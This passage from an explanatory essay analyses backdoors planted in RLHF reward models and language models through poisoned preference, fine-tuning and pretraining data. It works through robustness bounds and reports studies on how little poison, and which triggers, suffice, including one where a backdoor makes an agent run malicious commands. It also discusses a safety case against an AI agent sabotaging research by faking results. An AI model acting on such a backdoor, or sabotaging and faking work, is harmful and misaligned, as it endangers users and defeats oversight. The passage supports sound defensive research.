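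Rare failures can matter in large-scale use even without an attacker. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that harmful outputs from apparently safe models were often rare for a given prompt but would still occur at the scale of deployment. These failures arise from random variation in the model's answers, whereas a trigger backdoor depends on rare inputs. In both cases, the expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses.

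The reward scale can also hide how severe a harm is. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a useless recipe and a poisonous one may both lose 1. Widening the scale so that a poisonous recipe loses 1,000 would represent the harm better, but it would also loosen the bounds of Zhou and colleagues, which include a constant that grows exponentially with the largest possible difference in reward.

### When average performance is enough

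In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano describes conditions under which a good average is enough. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Among other things, this requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources.

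Frequent retraining is supposed to deal with the shift from p to q. If attackers suddenly flood the cooking assistant with quince prompts, it performs badly for a while. The developer collects those exchanges, people rate the pancakes as poor answers, and the next round of training makes such answers less likely. Each bad answer does little harm, so the total harm while the assistant adapts is also small.

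Christiano states the goal formally. Let ρ be the largest difference in expected utility that a single decision can make, assuming aligned decisions afterwards. Let k be the delay before the system can learn from a decision, counted in decisions, and T the total number of decisions. The system should achieve a total utility within a constant times

ρk√T

of what an aligned system would achieve. Take ρ = 1, k = 100 and a constant of 1. Over a million decisions the permitted shortfall is 100,000, or 10% of the largest possible loss. Over 100 million it is one million, or 1%. The shortfall per decision keeps falling, but the bound is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

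The argument for the bound adds up the differences between the actual and the aligned decision at each step. If developers could measure those differences exactly and the training problem were convex, the bound would follow from standard results about online learning. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, so Christiano relies on a heuristic argument that it would behave similarly.

Retraining a poisoned system removes the quince backdoor only if the new ratings are honest, and the attacker planted it by submitting false ones. An attacker with many triggers could also switch to a new one after each round of retraining. The low-stakes argument is strongest when each failure does little harm, failures are visible, and the attacker can't influence the ratings used for retraining. Christiano warns that even then, a low-stakes world could deteriorate in thousands of small steps that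 nobody understands.

### Low stakes in a safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses this condition to turn an average error rate into an argument for safety. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper's hypothetical case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Developers train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge decides who wins. The case mainly addresses the danger that the agent might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results.

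The argument has four parts:

1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. Systems that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate, here called e, below a set limit.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth part relies on the stakes being low. Buhl and colleagues can't tell where the human feedback fails, so they treat every error as the worst one available to the agent. They argue that successful sabotage would take at least Z bad actions in one run, and that the agent can't make that many. The setting is meant to keep Z high. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and produces a research paper. Its developers accept the paper only if it passes several further debates, and they reset the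 datacentre before the next run.

A backdoor shows how much this argument depends on the third part. Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions, e is 1% and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. The average run contains ten errors. If errors were independent, only about one run in five million would contain 30. But an average of 1% across many runs is also compatible with a trigger that appears in one run in 100 and makes every action in it bad. In general, the share of runs with at least Z errors can be as high as

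1,000 × e / Z,

which is one in three here. This is the B/p calculation again, with runs in place of prompts. To rule out sabotage, the limit on errors has to hold within each run, including triggered ones. The sketch relies on continued training to maintain it, with a debate about every action and an update every k steps.

Buhl and colleagues also give a version that counts lost utility instead of asking whether an outcome is acceptable. It adds a term to Christiano's bound, making the permitted shortfall proportional to

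ρk√T + ρe′T,

where e′ is the error rate left after training. With ρ = 1, k = 100 and e′ = 1%, the two terms are equal at 100 million decisions. Beyond that point the leftover errors dominate, and the average loss per decision stops falling much below ρe′. The developer can tolerate that loss indefinitely only if ρ is small.

The stakes can also rise after the safety case is written. Buhl and colleagues note that continued training could make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to do the same harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for paying too little attention to hazards over a system's whole life, a concern that is central to safety cases in established safety-critical industries. This concern is particularly relevant to a claim that single errors do little harm, because a new tool or permission could make the claim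 false.

Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques can support a strong version of their argument, and they expect the low-stakes condition to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. In a high-stakes setting, the fourth part of the argument fails by definition, and the third fails because developers can't wait for errors and then train them away. The UK AI Security Institute, where the work originated, lists getting from training error bounds to worst-case guarantees as a separate research problem from providing correct feedback.

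## Checking whether the model class rules out the backdoor

So far, we have assumed that the cooking assistant's behaviour on quince prompts can be independent of its behaviour on other prompts. In some models, it can't. If a few shared weights determine the reward of every answer, an attacker can't change the rewards on quince prompts without changing them elsewhere too. A proof that the weights are nearly right then applies to triggered prompts as much as to clean ones.

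### A bound that holds at every prompt

Take a one-step task with a linear reward, r(s, a) = θ*·φ(s, a), where s is the prompt, a is the answer and θ* is the vector of true weights. The feature vector φ is known in advance and has length at most 1. Training produces an estimate θ̂, and Δ is the length of θ̂ − θ*. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

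|θ̂·φ(s, a) − θ*·φ(s, a)| ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ · ‖φ(s, a)‖ ≤ Δ.

The estimated reward is therefore within Δ of the true one for every prompt and answer, however rare the prompt.

Now suppose the policy is greedy, meaning it always gives the answer with the highest estimated reward. Call that answer â and the truly best answer a*.

1. The estimated reward of a* is at least r(s, a*) − Δ.
2. The estimated reward of â is at least as high as that of a*, because the policy chose â.
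3. The true reward of â is at least its estimated reward minus Δ.

Together these give r(s, a*) − r(s, â) ≤ 2Δ. If Δ is 0.02, the assistant loses at most 0.04 on any prompt, so a backdoor that causes a loss of 1 is impossible. The bound holds for every input and does not involve p or q.

RLHF policies usually aren't greedy, because of the penalty that keeps them near the reference policy. The exact solution of the penalised problem weights each answer by e^(r/β), so an error of Δ in the rewards can change an answer's probability by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/β). With Δ = 0.02, that factor is 1.5 for β = 0.1 but 55 for β = 0.01.

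Mandal and colleagues use the same inequality to prove their uniform-coverage theorem. They apply it to each situation and action separately before averaging, so their proof establishes more about the reward model than the theorem states. They bound the policy learner's error only on average, but in a one-step task the developer can choose actions greedily instead of using the policy learner.

The argument also needs the reward to be linear on triggered prompts, not just on typical ones. If the best linear approximation has error at most m on every input, the bound becomes 2Δ + 2m. An approximation that is accurate on average could still be poor on triggered prompts, which would reopen the original gap.

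### How much honest data the bound needs

For Δ to be small, the data must determine the weights in every direction, so the theorem requires uniform coverage ξ of at least 5ε, or 0.05 here. The factor of 5 comes from the proof, which needs the likelihood to have curvature in every direction on the honest comparisons left after the attack and the trimming. The proof's lower bound on that curvature is proportional to ξ/4 − ε, which falls to zero at ξ = 4ε.

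A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as "the prompt mentions quinces", has the same value for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels. The developer can leave it out because it can't affect which answer is better. To carry a trigger, a feature must also depend on the response, as "the prompt mentions quinces and the answer recommends pancakes" does. When the prompt mentions quinces and exactly one answer recommends pancakes, this feature equals 1 for that answer and 0 for the other. Otherwise it cancels too.

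The average squared difference in this feature is the share of comparisons in which it doesn't cancel. Coverage of 0.05 therefore requires the feature to be active in at least 5% of clean comparisons, or 5,000 of the 100,000. (If the feature could range from −1 to 1, a squared difference could reach 4, and 1.25% might be enough.) Quinces come up in about ten, so coverage is no more than about 0.0001. That is enough only if ε is at most 0.00002, or two corrupted comparisons. The theorem also needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε², and 1/ε² is 2.5 billion at that ε.

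A simple count shows why the condition is so demanding. Suppose pancakes are worse than the alternative by 1, so honest labellers prefer them 27% of the time. If the attacker overwrites 1,000 of 5,000 honest comparisons, pancakes win about 2,080 of the 5,000, or 42%, and ordinary maximum likelihood still ranks them lower. The order reverses only if there were fewer than about 3,200 honest comparisons to begin with. With ten, pancakes win nearly every time. If pancakes were worse by only 0.2, the attacker could reverse the order even with almost 10,000 honest comparisons remaining, but the assistant would then lose only 0.2.

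Meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee a small Δ. Mandal and colleagues bound it by a constant times

(ε/ξ) · e^(2L + √(ln(1/(2δε)))),

where L is the largest feature length. With L = 1, δ = 5%, ε = 1%, ξ = 0.05 and a constant of 1, this is about 20. To exclude a loss of 1, Δ must be below 0.5, which would take a ξ above 2. That is impossible with two or more features, since ξ can't exceed 4/d. The label-flip bound of Zhou and colleagues also works through the parameter error, so it too holds at every prompt for a greedy policy, but at 1% corruption it is informative only with fewer than five features.

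A developer could leave out the quince feature and give the model only broader ones, such as "the prompt is about fruit and the answer is sweet". Forged comparisons about quinces then affect the same weights as honest comparisons about apples and pears, which greatly outnumber them, so the model class does limit the attack. But the assistant also can't learn anything specific to quinces, such as that they usually need cooking, so the true reward may no longer be linear in the model's features on prompts about quinces.

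Language models are far from meeting these conditions. If a reward model's last layer receives 4,096 numbers and only that layer is trained, ξ is at most about 0.001, even if the data vary equally in every direction. The condition ξ ≥ 5ε then allows about 20 corrupted comparisons in 100,000. If the developer also fine-tunes earlier layers, the poisoned data help determine the features, so the assumption of a known φ fails.

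### Why weaker coverage gives only an average

Mandal and colleagues' other two coverage assumptions can hold no matter how rare the quinces are. A relative condition number compares how much the target policy and the data vary in each direction. If quinces become ten times rarer, both quantities fall tenfold in the quince direction, so their ratio doesn't change. The generalized coverage ratio, mᵀΣ⁻²m, doesn't change either if the quince features are zero on all other prompts. The quince parts of m and Σ both shrink tenfold, and the formula in effect divides the square of the first by the square of the second.

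Because these conditions tolerate rare directions, the proof can't bound the length of the error vector. It applies the Cauchy-Schwarz step to an expectation instead:

average reward error ≤ √(average squared reward error under the target policy) ≤ √α · √(average squared reward error in the data).

For one-step tasks, the proof limits the average squared error in the predicted preference probabilities to a constant times ε√d, plus sampling error. With ten features, ε = 1% and a constant of 1, the first term is about 0.03. Predicting the wrong winner with certainty on every quince comparison would add at most 0.0001 to the average squared error.

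It is possible to recover a bound for a single comparison, but it depends on how rare the comparison is. If v is the average squared error in reward differences, and Σ_diff is the matrix of average squares and products of the feature differences x, then the error on one comparison is at most

√v · √(xᵀ Σ_diff⁻¹ x).

The second factor is large when x points in a direction the data rarely cover. For a quince feature active in one comparison in 10,000, this factor is 100, so even if √v were only 0.01, the error on quince comparisons could be 1.

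### Room for a second rule

Coverage measures how firmly the data determine a linear model. Manoj and Blum approach the same problem from the model's side, by asking how much a class of classifiers can memorise on top of the task it is meant to learn. Their measure, memorization capacity, is the largest number k for which there are k separate, non-empty sets of inputs such that, for every way of assigning a label to each set, some classifier in the class

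- gives each set its assigned label, and
- agrees with the true classifier with probability 1 on natural data.

The capacity is at most the VC dimension. For backdoors, the relevant sets are those an attacker can produce by adding an allowed patch to natural inputs.

If the capacity for such sets is at least 1, a successful backdoor attack exists. If it is k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label. If it is zero, no attack can succeed under Manoj and Blum's definition. That definition requires that, for any number of clean examples, some classifier in the class fits all the clean and poisoned examples.

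A linear classifier can contain both the true rule and a backdoor. Suppose that inputs have d features but natural data vary in only s directions, and that the attacker's patch adds a component in one of the unused directions. Let R be the largest absolute score that the true classifier gives any clean training example. The backdoored classifier keeps all the true weights and adds a weight on the unused direction, large enough to move every patched training example's score by at least 2R towards the target label. Clean inputs have no component in that direction, so their scores stay the same. Without the added weight, the training examples' scores favour the other label by at most R, so the shift gives every patched one the target label.

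With linear classifiers and patches that add a fixed vector, the capacity is at least d − s. If there are 1,000 features (d) and the data vary in 300 directions (s), there is room for at least 700 triggers. Uniform coverage rules out this spare room, because ξ > 0 means that the data use every direction. The stronger condition ξ ≥ 5ε also rules out directions that honest data use so little that the attacker could outweigh the honest data there.

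The attacker may not even need to know which directions are free. Manoj and Blum prove that a random direction is very likely to work if d is at least a constant times

s · log(s/δ) / γ²,

where γ is the margin, or the smallest distance from a clean input to the true decision boundary, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With s = 10, γ = 0.1, δ = 5% and a constant of 1, about 5,300 features are enough. A random vector of length 1 in that many dimensions has a component of only about 0.04 in the directions that the data use. This is less than the margin, so the patch leaves the true labels alone, and nearly all of it lies where the classifier has no clean data to constrain it.

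When the data covers a whole convex region, the class of linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin has no spare capacity. Any change to the boundary misclassifies a wedge of the region, and natural inputs fall in that wedge with positive probability. But a more flexible class can have spare capacity even when the data covers the whole input space. Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label changes twice along the line, and the class allows up to ten changes. The capacity is then at least four, because eight changes are left over and a classifier can use two of them to isolate a single point, which has zero probability.

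Zero capacity still allows errors on rare natural inputs, because the definition only counts classifiers that agree perfectly on natural data. For example, tilting a linear boundary very slightly might misclassify only one natural input in a million. The tilted classifier doesn't count towards capacity, but a clean sample of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none of the inputs it misclassifies. Quinces don't count towards capacity either, because they occur naturally.

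Limiting the size of the weights can help even when restricting the model class doesn't. Manoj and Blum consider linear classifiers that must give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, with a weight vector no longer than 1/γ. If the patch moves an input by at most γ, a backdoor would have to change the score by at least 2 over that distance, which takes a weight vector of length at least 2/γ, twice the limit. The learner therefore can't fit a sufficiently poisoned dataset perfectly, and this failure reveals the attack. The test wouldn't work on preference data, because honest labels already contradict one another. A single word may also change a language model's features by much more than a small patch would.

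Manoj and Blum's theorems concern classifiers, and nobody has calculated a comparable capacity for the large reward models used in practice. But Rando and Tramèr's reward models learned to respond to a secret word, so at least some such models have enough capacity to learn a second rule.

### Why trimming can keep the poison

The 1% of comparisons that trimmed maximum likelihood drops could all be honest, and with a flexible model class, its objective can favour dropping only honest ones. The calculation below is derived from the trimmed objective and is not stated by Mandal and colleagues. It doesn't contradict their theorem, because the rare trigger violates the theorem's coverage assumption.

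Suppose the model has a separate weight for recommending pancakes with quinces, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The attacker has submitted 1,000 quince comparisons in which pancakes always win. The model can fit them by setting the reward difference on quince prompts to its maximum of 1, without changing its rewards on other prompts. The table compares the attacker's labels with honest ones.

| Recorded label | Probability under the fitted model | Log-probability |
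|---|---|---|
| Forged label favouring pancakes with quinces | 73% | −0.31 |
| Honest label, two equally good answers | 50% | −0.69 |
| Honest label for an answer worse by 1 | 27% | −1.31 |

No honest label can fit better than the forged ones, and many fit worse. One way to discard 1,000 comparisons is to drop all the forgeries and learn the true rewards. Another is to keep the forgeries, learn the backdoor and drop the 1,000 honest labels that fit worst, all of which favour the worse answer. Each swap of an honest label for a forged one raises the total log-probability by between 0.38 and 1, so the 1,000 swaps raise it by 380 to 1,000. Learning the backdoor makes the ten honest quince comparisons fit worse, but this lowers the total by at most 10. The trimmed objective is therefore higher with the backdoor than without it.

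The alternating algorithm will probably reach the same result, unless the filter for outlying features has already removed the forgeries. With all weights at zero, every label fits equally well, so the first choice of which comparisons to drop is arbitrary. If the algorithm drops them at random, about 990 of the 1,000 forgeries remain. The next fit learns the quince weight from these forgeries, which are then among the best-fitting labels in the dataset. Later rounds drop honest comparisons, mainly those where people disagreed or made mistakes.

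There is some evidence on the other side. Manoj and Blum describe a similar defence for classifiers, iterative trimmed loss minimization, which repeatedly trains on the examples with the lowest loss. It assumes that clean examples have lower loss than poisoned ones, which they report held in earlier experiments. This assumption is more plausible for images, where most clean labels are unambiguous, than for preferences. If a neural network learns ordinary patterns before the trigger, trimming early in training could also remove the poisoned examples while the network still fits them badly.

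### Which triggers succeed

Even when a model class can represent a backdoor, some triggers work better than others. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* identifies three factors that determine an attack's success: the share of poisoned data, the trigger's direction and size, and the distribution of clean data. It counts an attack as successful if the poisoned model's errors on clean inputs and on triggered inputs are each at most a constant multiple of a clean model's ordinary error. On triggered inputs, an error means failing to give the attacker's label.

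The poisoned share ρ affects the error bounds through the same division as in B/p. If a model has average error e on the poisoned distribution, the upper bound on its clean error contains the term e/(1 − ρ), and the bound for triggered inputs contains e/ρ. At ρ = 1% and e = 0.002, these terms are about 0.002 and 0.2. A small share therefore protects clean performance but gives the attacker less assurance that the trigger will work. The results on trigger size assume a fixed ρ, and the paper leaves open when an attack can succeed as ρ approaches zero.

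When clean data are Gaussian, a trigger works best in the direction in which the data vary least. Even there, its size must grow in proportion to √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples, so going from 100,000 examples to 10 million raises the required size by only 18%. If clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any size works there, which matches Manoj and Blum's result for unused directions.

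The paper's image experiments support the claim about size. The trigger was a square patch in the corner of each image. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, raising the patch's brightness from 15 to 30 on a scale of 0 to 255 increased the attack's success rate from 87% to 99%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 90% to 93%.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, reach a different conclusion because they let the trigger's strength differ between training and use. An attacker may be able to edit training images freely but later have to rely on a small sticker on a road sign. They keep the strength in use fixed, vary the training strength t, and find that the attack works best at a finite t. For linear models trained with squared loss, the weight that the model learns for the trigger is approximately

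a·t / (b + c·t²),

where a, b and c depend on the data, the training method and the poisoned share. The weight peaks at t = √(b/c). If all three constants equal 1, it is 0.5 at t = 1 but only about 0.1 at t = 10. A very strong training trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that a small weight is enough, and a weaker trigger in use then has little effect. The formula also implies that the best training strength grows roughly as one over the square root of the poisoned share, so an attacker who goes from 5% to 1% should make the training trigger about 2.2 times as strong.

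Flynn and colleagues prove that attack success also peaks at a finite training trigger strength under logistic loss, the loss that reward models use. Their theory assumes Gaussian data, a linear classifier and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes. To test it beyond those assumptions, they trained ResNet-18, a neural network, to separate two classes of CIFAR10 images with 5% of the training data poisoned. Attack success again peaked at a finite strength, and triggers worked best in directions where the images varied least. Clean accuracy rose as the training trigger got stronger, because strongly marked examples interfere less with learning the real task.

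An attacker who can use exactly the same trigger during training and afterwards doesn't face this trade-off. This is easy with text, since anyone can type a secret word just as it appeared in the forged comparisons. The finite peak would matter if the forged prompts each mentioned quinces five times and the attacker later wanted a single mention to activate the backdoor.

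## Measuring clean and triggered behaviour separately

To test whether training on poisoned data produces a backdoor, researchers poison the training data themselves. Because they know the trigger, they can score the trained model on ordinary inputs and then on the same inputs with the trigger added.

### One reward model, two accuracies

In 2023, Rando and Tramèr ran this test on a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons in which people had picked the less harmful of two answers. In a random share of the comparisons, they added a secret word to the prompt and swapped which answer was marked as less harmful. This changes prompts as well as labels, so a theorem that covers only label flips wouldn't apply. They then measured the accuracy of reward models on about 2,200 new comparisons, with and without the word. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the model gives the higher reward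 to the answer people preferred.

The table gives their results for a model with 7 billion parameters. The last two columns, calculated from their scores, give the accuracy on a mixture of clean and triggered comparisons.

| Poisoned comparisons | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy | Average, 1 in 10,000 triggered | Average, 1 in 10 triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
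| 0.5% (212) | 74.5% | 42.5% | 74.5% | 71.3% |
| 1% (about 425) | 74.6% | 42.3% | 74.6% | 71.4% |
| 5% (about 2,130) | 74.4% | 28.2% | 74.4% | 69.8% |
| 10% (4,253) | 74.1% | 27.2% | 74.1% | 69.4% |

A reward model trained with 212 poisoned comparisons scores the more harmful answer higher in most triggered comparisons, yet its clean accuracy is slightly higher than the unpoisoned model's (a difference small enough to be chance). If the secret word were as common as quinces, the failure would lower average accuracy by 0.003 percentage points, and an evaluator who saw only the average would choose the poisoned model. The poisoned model would score worse only if triggered comparisons made up more than 4% of the test.

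Triggered accuracy levels off near 27% because the backdoor then reverses every choice the unpoisoned reward model would make. The unpoisoned model is right 73% of the time, so a model that reversed all its choices would be right 100 − 73 = 27% of the time.

A 13-billion-parameter model gave similar results, with 75.0% clean and 45.1% triggered accuracy at 0.5% poison. Six other strings, one of them a single character, worked about as well as the original secret word.

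### From the reward model to the policy

The policy was much harder to poison than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained policies against their poisoned reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policies gave harmful answers to triggered prompts across topics only once about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, ten times the share that had broken the reward model. On clean prompts they stayed as harmless as before. Poisoning 3% was enough if PPO went through the data twice or if the attacker poisoned only prompts about one topic, though in the single-topic case the backdoor mostly stayed within that topic.

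Rando and Tramèr suggest two reasons for this resistance. PPO trains on answers that the policy writes itself, so the attacker can't supply them. RLHF is also designed to handle a lot of honest disagreement between labellers, which may make it more robust to poisoned labels. If these results carried over to the cooking assistant, a 1% budget would probably corrupt the reward model on quince prompts but might not corrupt the policy. A developer couldn't rely on this, though, because the share of poisoned data needed varies widely between models and training methods.

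### Similar clean scores, very different backdoors

The variation is clearest in DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) poisoned 22 open models this way in *PoisonBench*. In one task, the attacker poisoned 3% of the data, or about 4,800 comparisons, to make the model mention a particular brand or political subject whenever a prompt ended with a certain everyday phrase. Attack success is the increase in the percentage of triggered answers that mention the brand or subject, relative to an unpoisoned model. A stealth score of 100 means that, without the trigger, the poisoned model mentions it exactly as often as the unpoisoned one.

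Averaged over four targets, attack success ranged from 0.7 points for the model Yi-1.5-9b to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14b. Their stealth scores were nearly identical, at 99.4 and 99.3, so testing without the trigger would not have shown which model was vulnerable. Model size didn't reliably predict vulnerability either, since larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others.

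Results for one trigger also do little to predict results for another. For Llama-3-8b and the target "Tesla", attack success was 5.6 with the everyday phrase and 96.6 with an out-of-place word. The stealth score was above 99 for both triggers.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poison share r between 0.01% and 5%, and found that the logarithm of the target's frequency rises in a straight line with r. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change behaviour substantially. Their own fit for Llama-3-8b and the everyday phrase doesn't really support this. The formula is

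ln(frequency) = 143r − 7.4,

which gives a frequency of 0.06% without poison, 0.25% at r = 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. For this trigger, almost all of the effect comes from the last few percentage points. A more effective trigger would presumably need less poison.

Fu and colleagues also tested a trigger that becomes common without any effort from an attacker. They added the current year to every training prompt, using 2022 or 2023 for clean prompts and 2024 or 2025 for poisoned ones. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score was about 63 for prompts with any year from 2020 to 2023, and about 27 for 2024 and 2025. It stayed low for years absent from the training data, at 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027. If a system put the date in every prompt, an evaluation in 2023 would have found nothing wrong (p = 0), and from January 2024 every prompt would have contained the trigger (q = 100%).

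### Learning a preference without acting on it

A model can learn the attacker's preference and still rarely act on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) mainly studied supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. With 2% to 10% of the examples poisoned, the attack succeeded on 82% to 100% of triggered inputs in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario. They then tried direct preference optimisation (DPO) with 10% of the training data poisoned. The trigger was any prompt about AI, and the attacker wanted the answer to be negative about AI.

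| Model | Poisoned pairs in which the model favours the attacker's answer, before and after DPO | Negative answers to new triggered prompts, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% → 99.6% | 1% → 7% |

DPO only has to make the attacker's answer more probable than the alternative in each pair. Both answers can remain improbable compared with everything else the model might write, which may be why the learned preference has so little effect on new answers. An evaluator who measured only triggered preference accuracy would have greatly overestimated this backdoor's effect on what the model writes.

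Fu and colleagues reached a success score of 81.9 on one model with a third of the poison share that Wu and colleagues used. The two studies differ in model, trigger and target behaviour, and each DPO result of Wu and colleagues comes from a single training run, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. The clean scores don't help identify it. Qwen's helpfulness score rose from 58% to 77% during the poisoned training, but there was no run on clean data to show whether it would have risen further without the poison.

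### Poison spread over several training stages

Developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers before they train it on preferences, and an attacker may be able to poison both datasets. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how the two interact. Their fine-tuning data included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of these (2%) made the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase, and almost none without it. Clean preference training with either DPO or PPO then reduced triggered compliance to nearly zero.

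The backdoor was still useful to an attacker even though it seemed to be gone. In one small model, Qwen3 1.7B, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals (about 22 examples) and 1% of the preference comparisons produced harmful answers to every triggered request. Poisoning 1.5% of the comparisons and leaving the fine-tuning data clean produced harmful answers to 92.8% of triggered requests. Poisoning up to 4% of the refusals and no comparisons produced none. Sanderson and colleagues describe the first two attacks as having the same total budget, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes, and the first attack probably used fewer poisoned examples.

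With PPO, the attack generally worked only when both the refusals and the comparisons were poisoned. The three larger models became harmful on triggered prompts when 2% of the refusals and 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, but Qwen3 1.7B did not. Poisoning the comparisons alone had almost no effect, which conflicts with Rando and Tramèr's result at 5%. Their starting models had also been fine-tuned on poisoned data, although they report that the attack works without this step.

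These results show that the ε in a corruption-robustness theorem can leave out data that helps an attack succeed. It covers only corruption in the preference data, and the theorem takes the starting model as given. In the DPO example, an auditor would find that 1% of the comparisons were corrupted, which is within the limit of a theorem for ε = 1%. The 22 examples that helped the attack succeed are in another dataset, so they wouldn't count towards that limit.

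### A fixed count in a growing dataset

All the results so far describe poison as a share of the training data. Manoj and Blum's theory suggested that the attacker may need only a fixed number of examples, however much clean data there is. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied pretraining, the initial stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. The models learned from the attacker's documents to write gibberish after a trigger.

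The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. With 250, adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 200. A rise of 50 was enough for visibly broken text. Output without the trigger stayed coherent. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

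Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, while varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The models still refused when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar phrase. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and found that 200 poisoned prompts were enough to implant a backdoor with training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 tasks.

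If the number of corrupted comparisons stays fixed as a dataset grows, the corrupted fraction ε shrinks, so a theorem's guarantee looks stronger. The next table shows what would happen to the cooking assistant if an attacker always contributed 250 comparisons. It sets all constants to 1 and ignores sampling error.

| Comparisons | ε | Bound if B = ε | Bound if B = √ε | Honest comparisons that mention quinces | Honest comparisons that contain a secret string |
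|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 million | 0.025% | 0.00025 | 0.016 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 million | 0.0025% | 0.000025 | 0.005 | 1,000 | 0 |

Total failure on quinces lowers average performance by only 0.0001, but the bound B = ε excludes it at 10 million comparisons. This makes sense because the data then contain 1,000 honest quince comparisons and 250 forged ones. If honest labellers prefer pancakes 27% of the time, pancakes win about 520 of the 1,250, and the model learns that they are the worse answer. For a secret string that never occurs naturally, the bound still improves a hundredfold from the first row to the last, but there are no honest comparisons to contradict the attacker's.

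So we shouldn't expect the constant count to hold for natural triggers. Souly and colleagues used strings that hardly ever appear in ordinary text. In their fine-tuning experiments, they always used as many clean refusals as poisoned examples and increased only the number of harmless instructions, so the extra data didn't train the model to unlearn the trigger.

They also found that clean training afterwards weakens a backdoor, and that their pretraining backdoors didn't survive later fine-tuning. A developer who knows only that somebody planted 250 documents can't conclude that the finished model has a backdoor.

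### When pretraining poison reaches a finished agent

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that some pretraining backdoors do survive. They trained models on 100 billion tokens (units of text), then used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The attacker wanted the agent to download and run a malicious program.

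The attack used two triggers: a string of rare characters that doesn't occur in ordinary text, and any file path that contains a particular company's name. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the finished agent with 4 billion parameters issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% of prompts with the rare string. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. On tests of general ability after pretraining, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and an unpoisoned one scored 58.3%.

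The paper's abstract reports about 92% success at 0.1% poison and says that success remains above zero at 0.0005%. Those figures belong to different triggers, so they don't measure the effect of using less poison. For the rare string alone, with one training run at each share, the results were:

| Poison share | Prompts on which the finished agent issued the command |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% |
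| 0.0005% (2,500 documents) | 1.4% |

That is a 14-fold drop, not 66-fold. The test had about 1,000 prompts, so the last two rows represent roughly 8 and 14 prompts, and the difference between the rows is probably noise.

Hu and colleagues found a much weaker effect with ten times as many poisoned documents as Souly and colleagues used, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Hu and colleagues kept the size of the corpus fixed, so the number and share of poisoned documents fell together, and we can't tell from their results which one mattered. Their task was also harder, because the backdoor had to produce one specific command after three further stages of training. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish, which a model can produce in countless ways, and did so straight after pretraining. The number of poisoned documents needed may be nearly constant for a given behaviour and still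 differ greatly between behaviours.

The timing of the test mattered here too. Success was low immediately after pretraining because the models hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation, and it rose once clean fine-tuning taught them. Clean training revealed the backdoor here, whereas it hid the one in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments. An earlier test would not have predicted either result.

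The file-path trigger also shows the difference between p and q. Few users have folders named after that company, so p may be tiny in a developer's test data, but the company's own employees could encounter the trigger all day.

### No trigger test of a provably robust method

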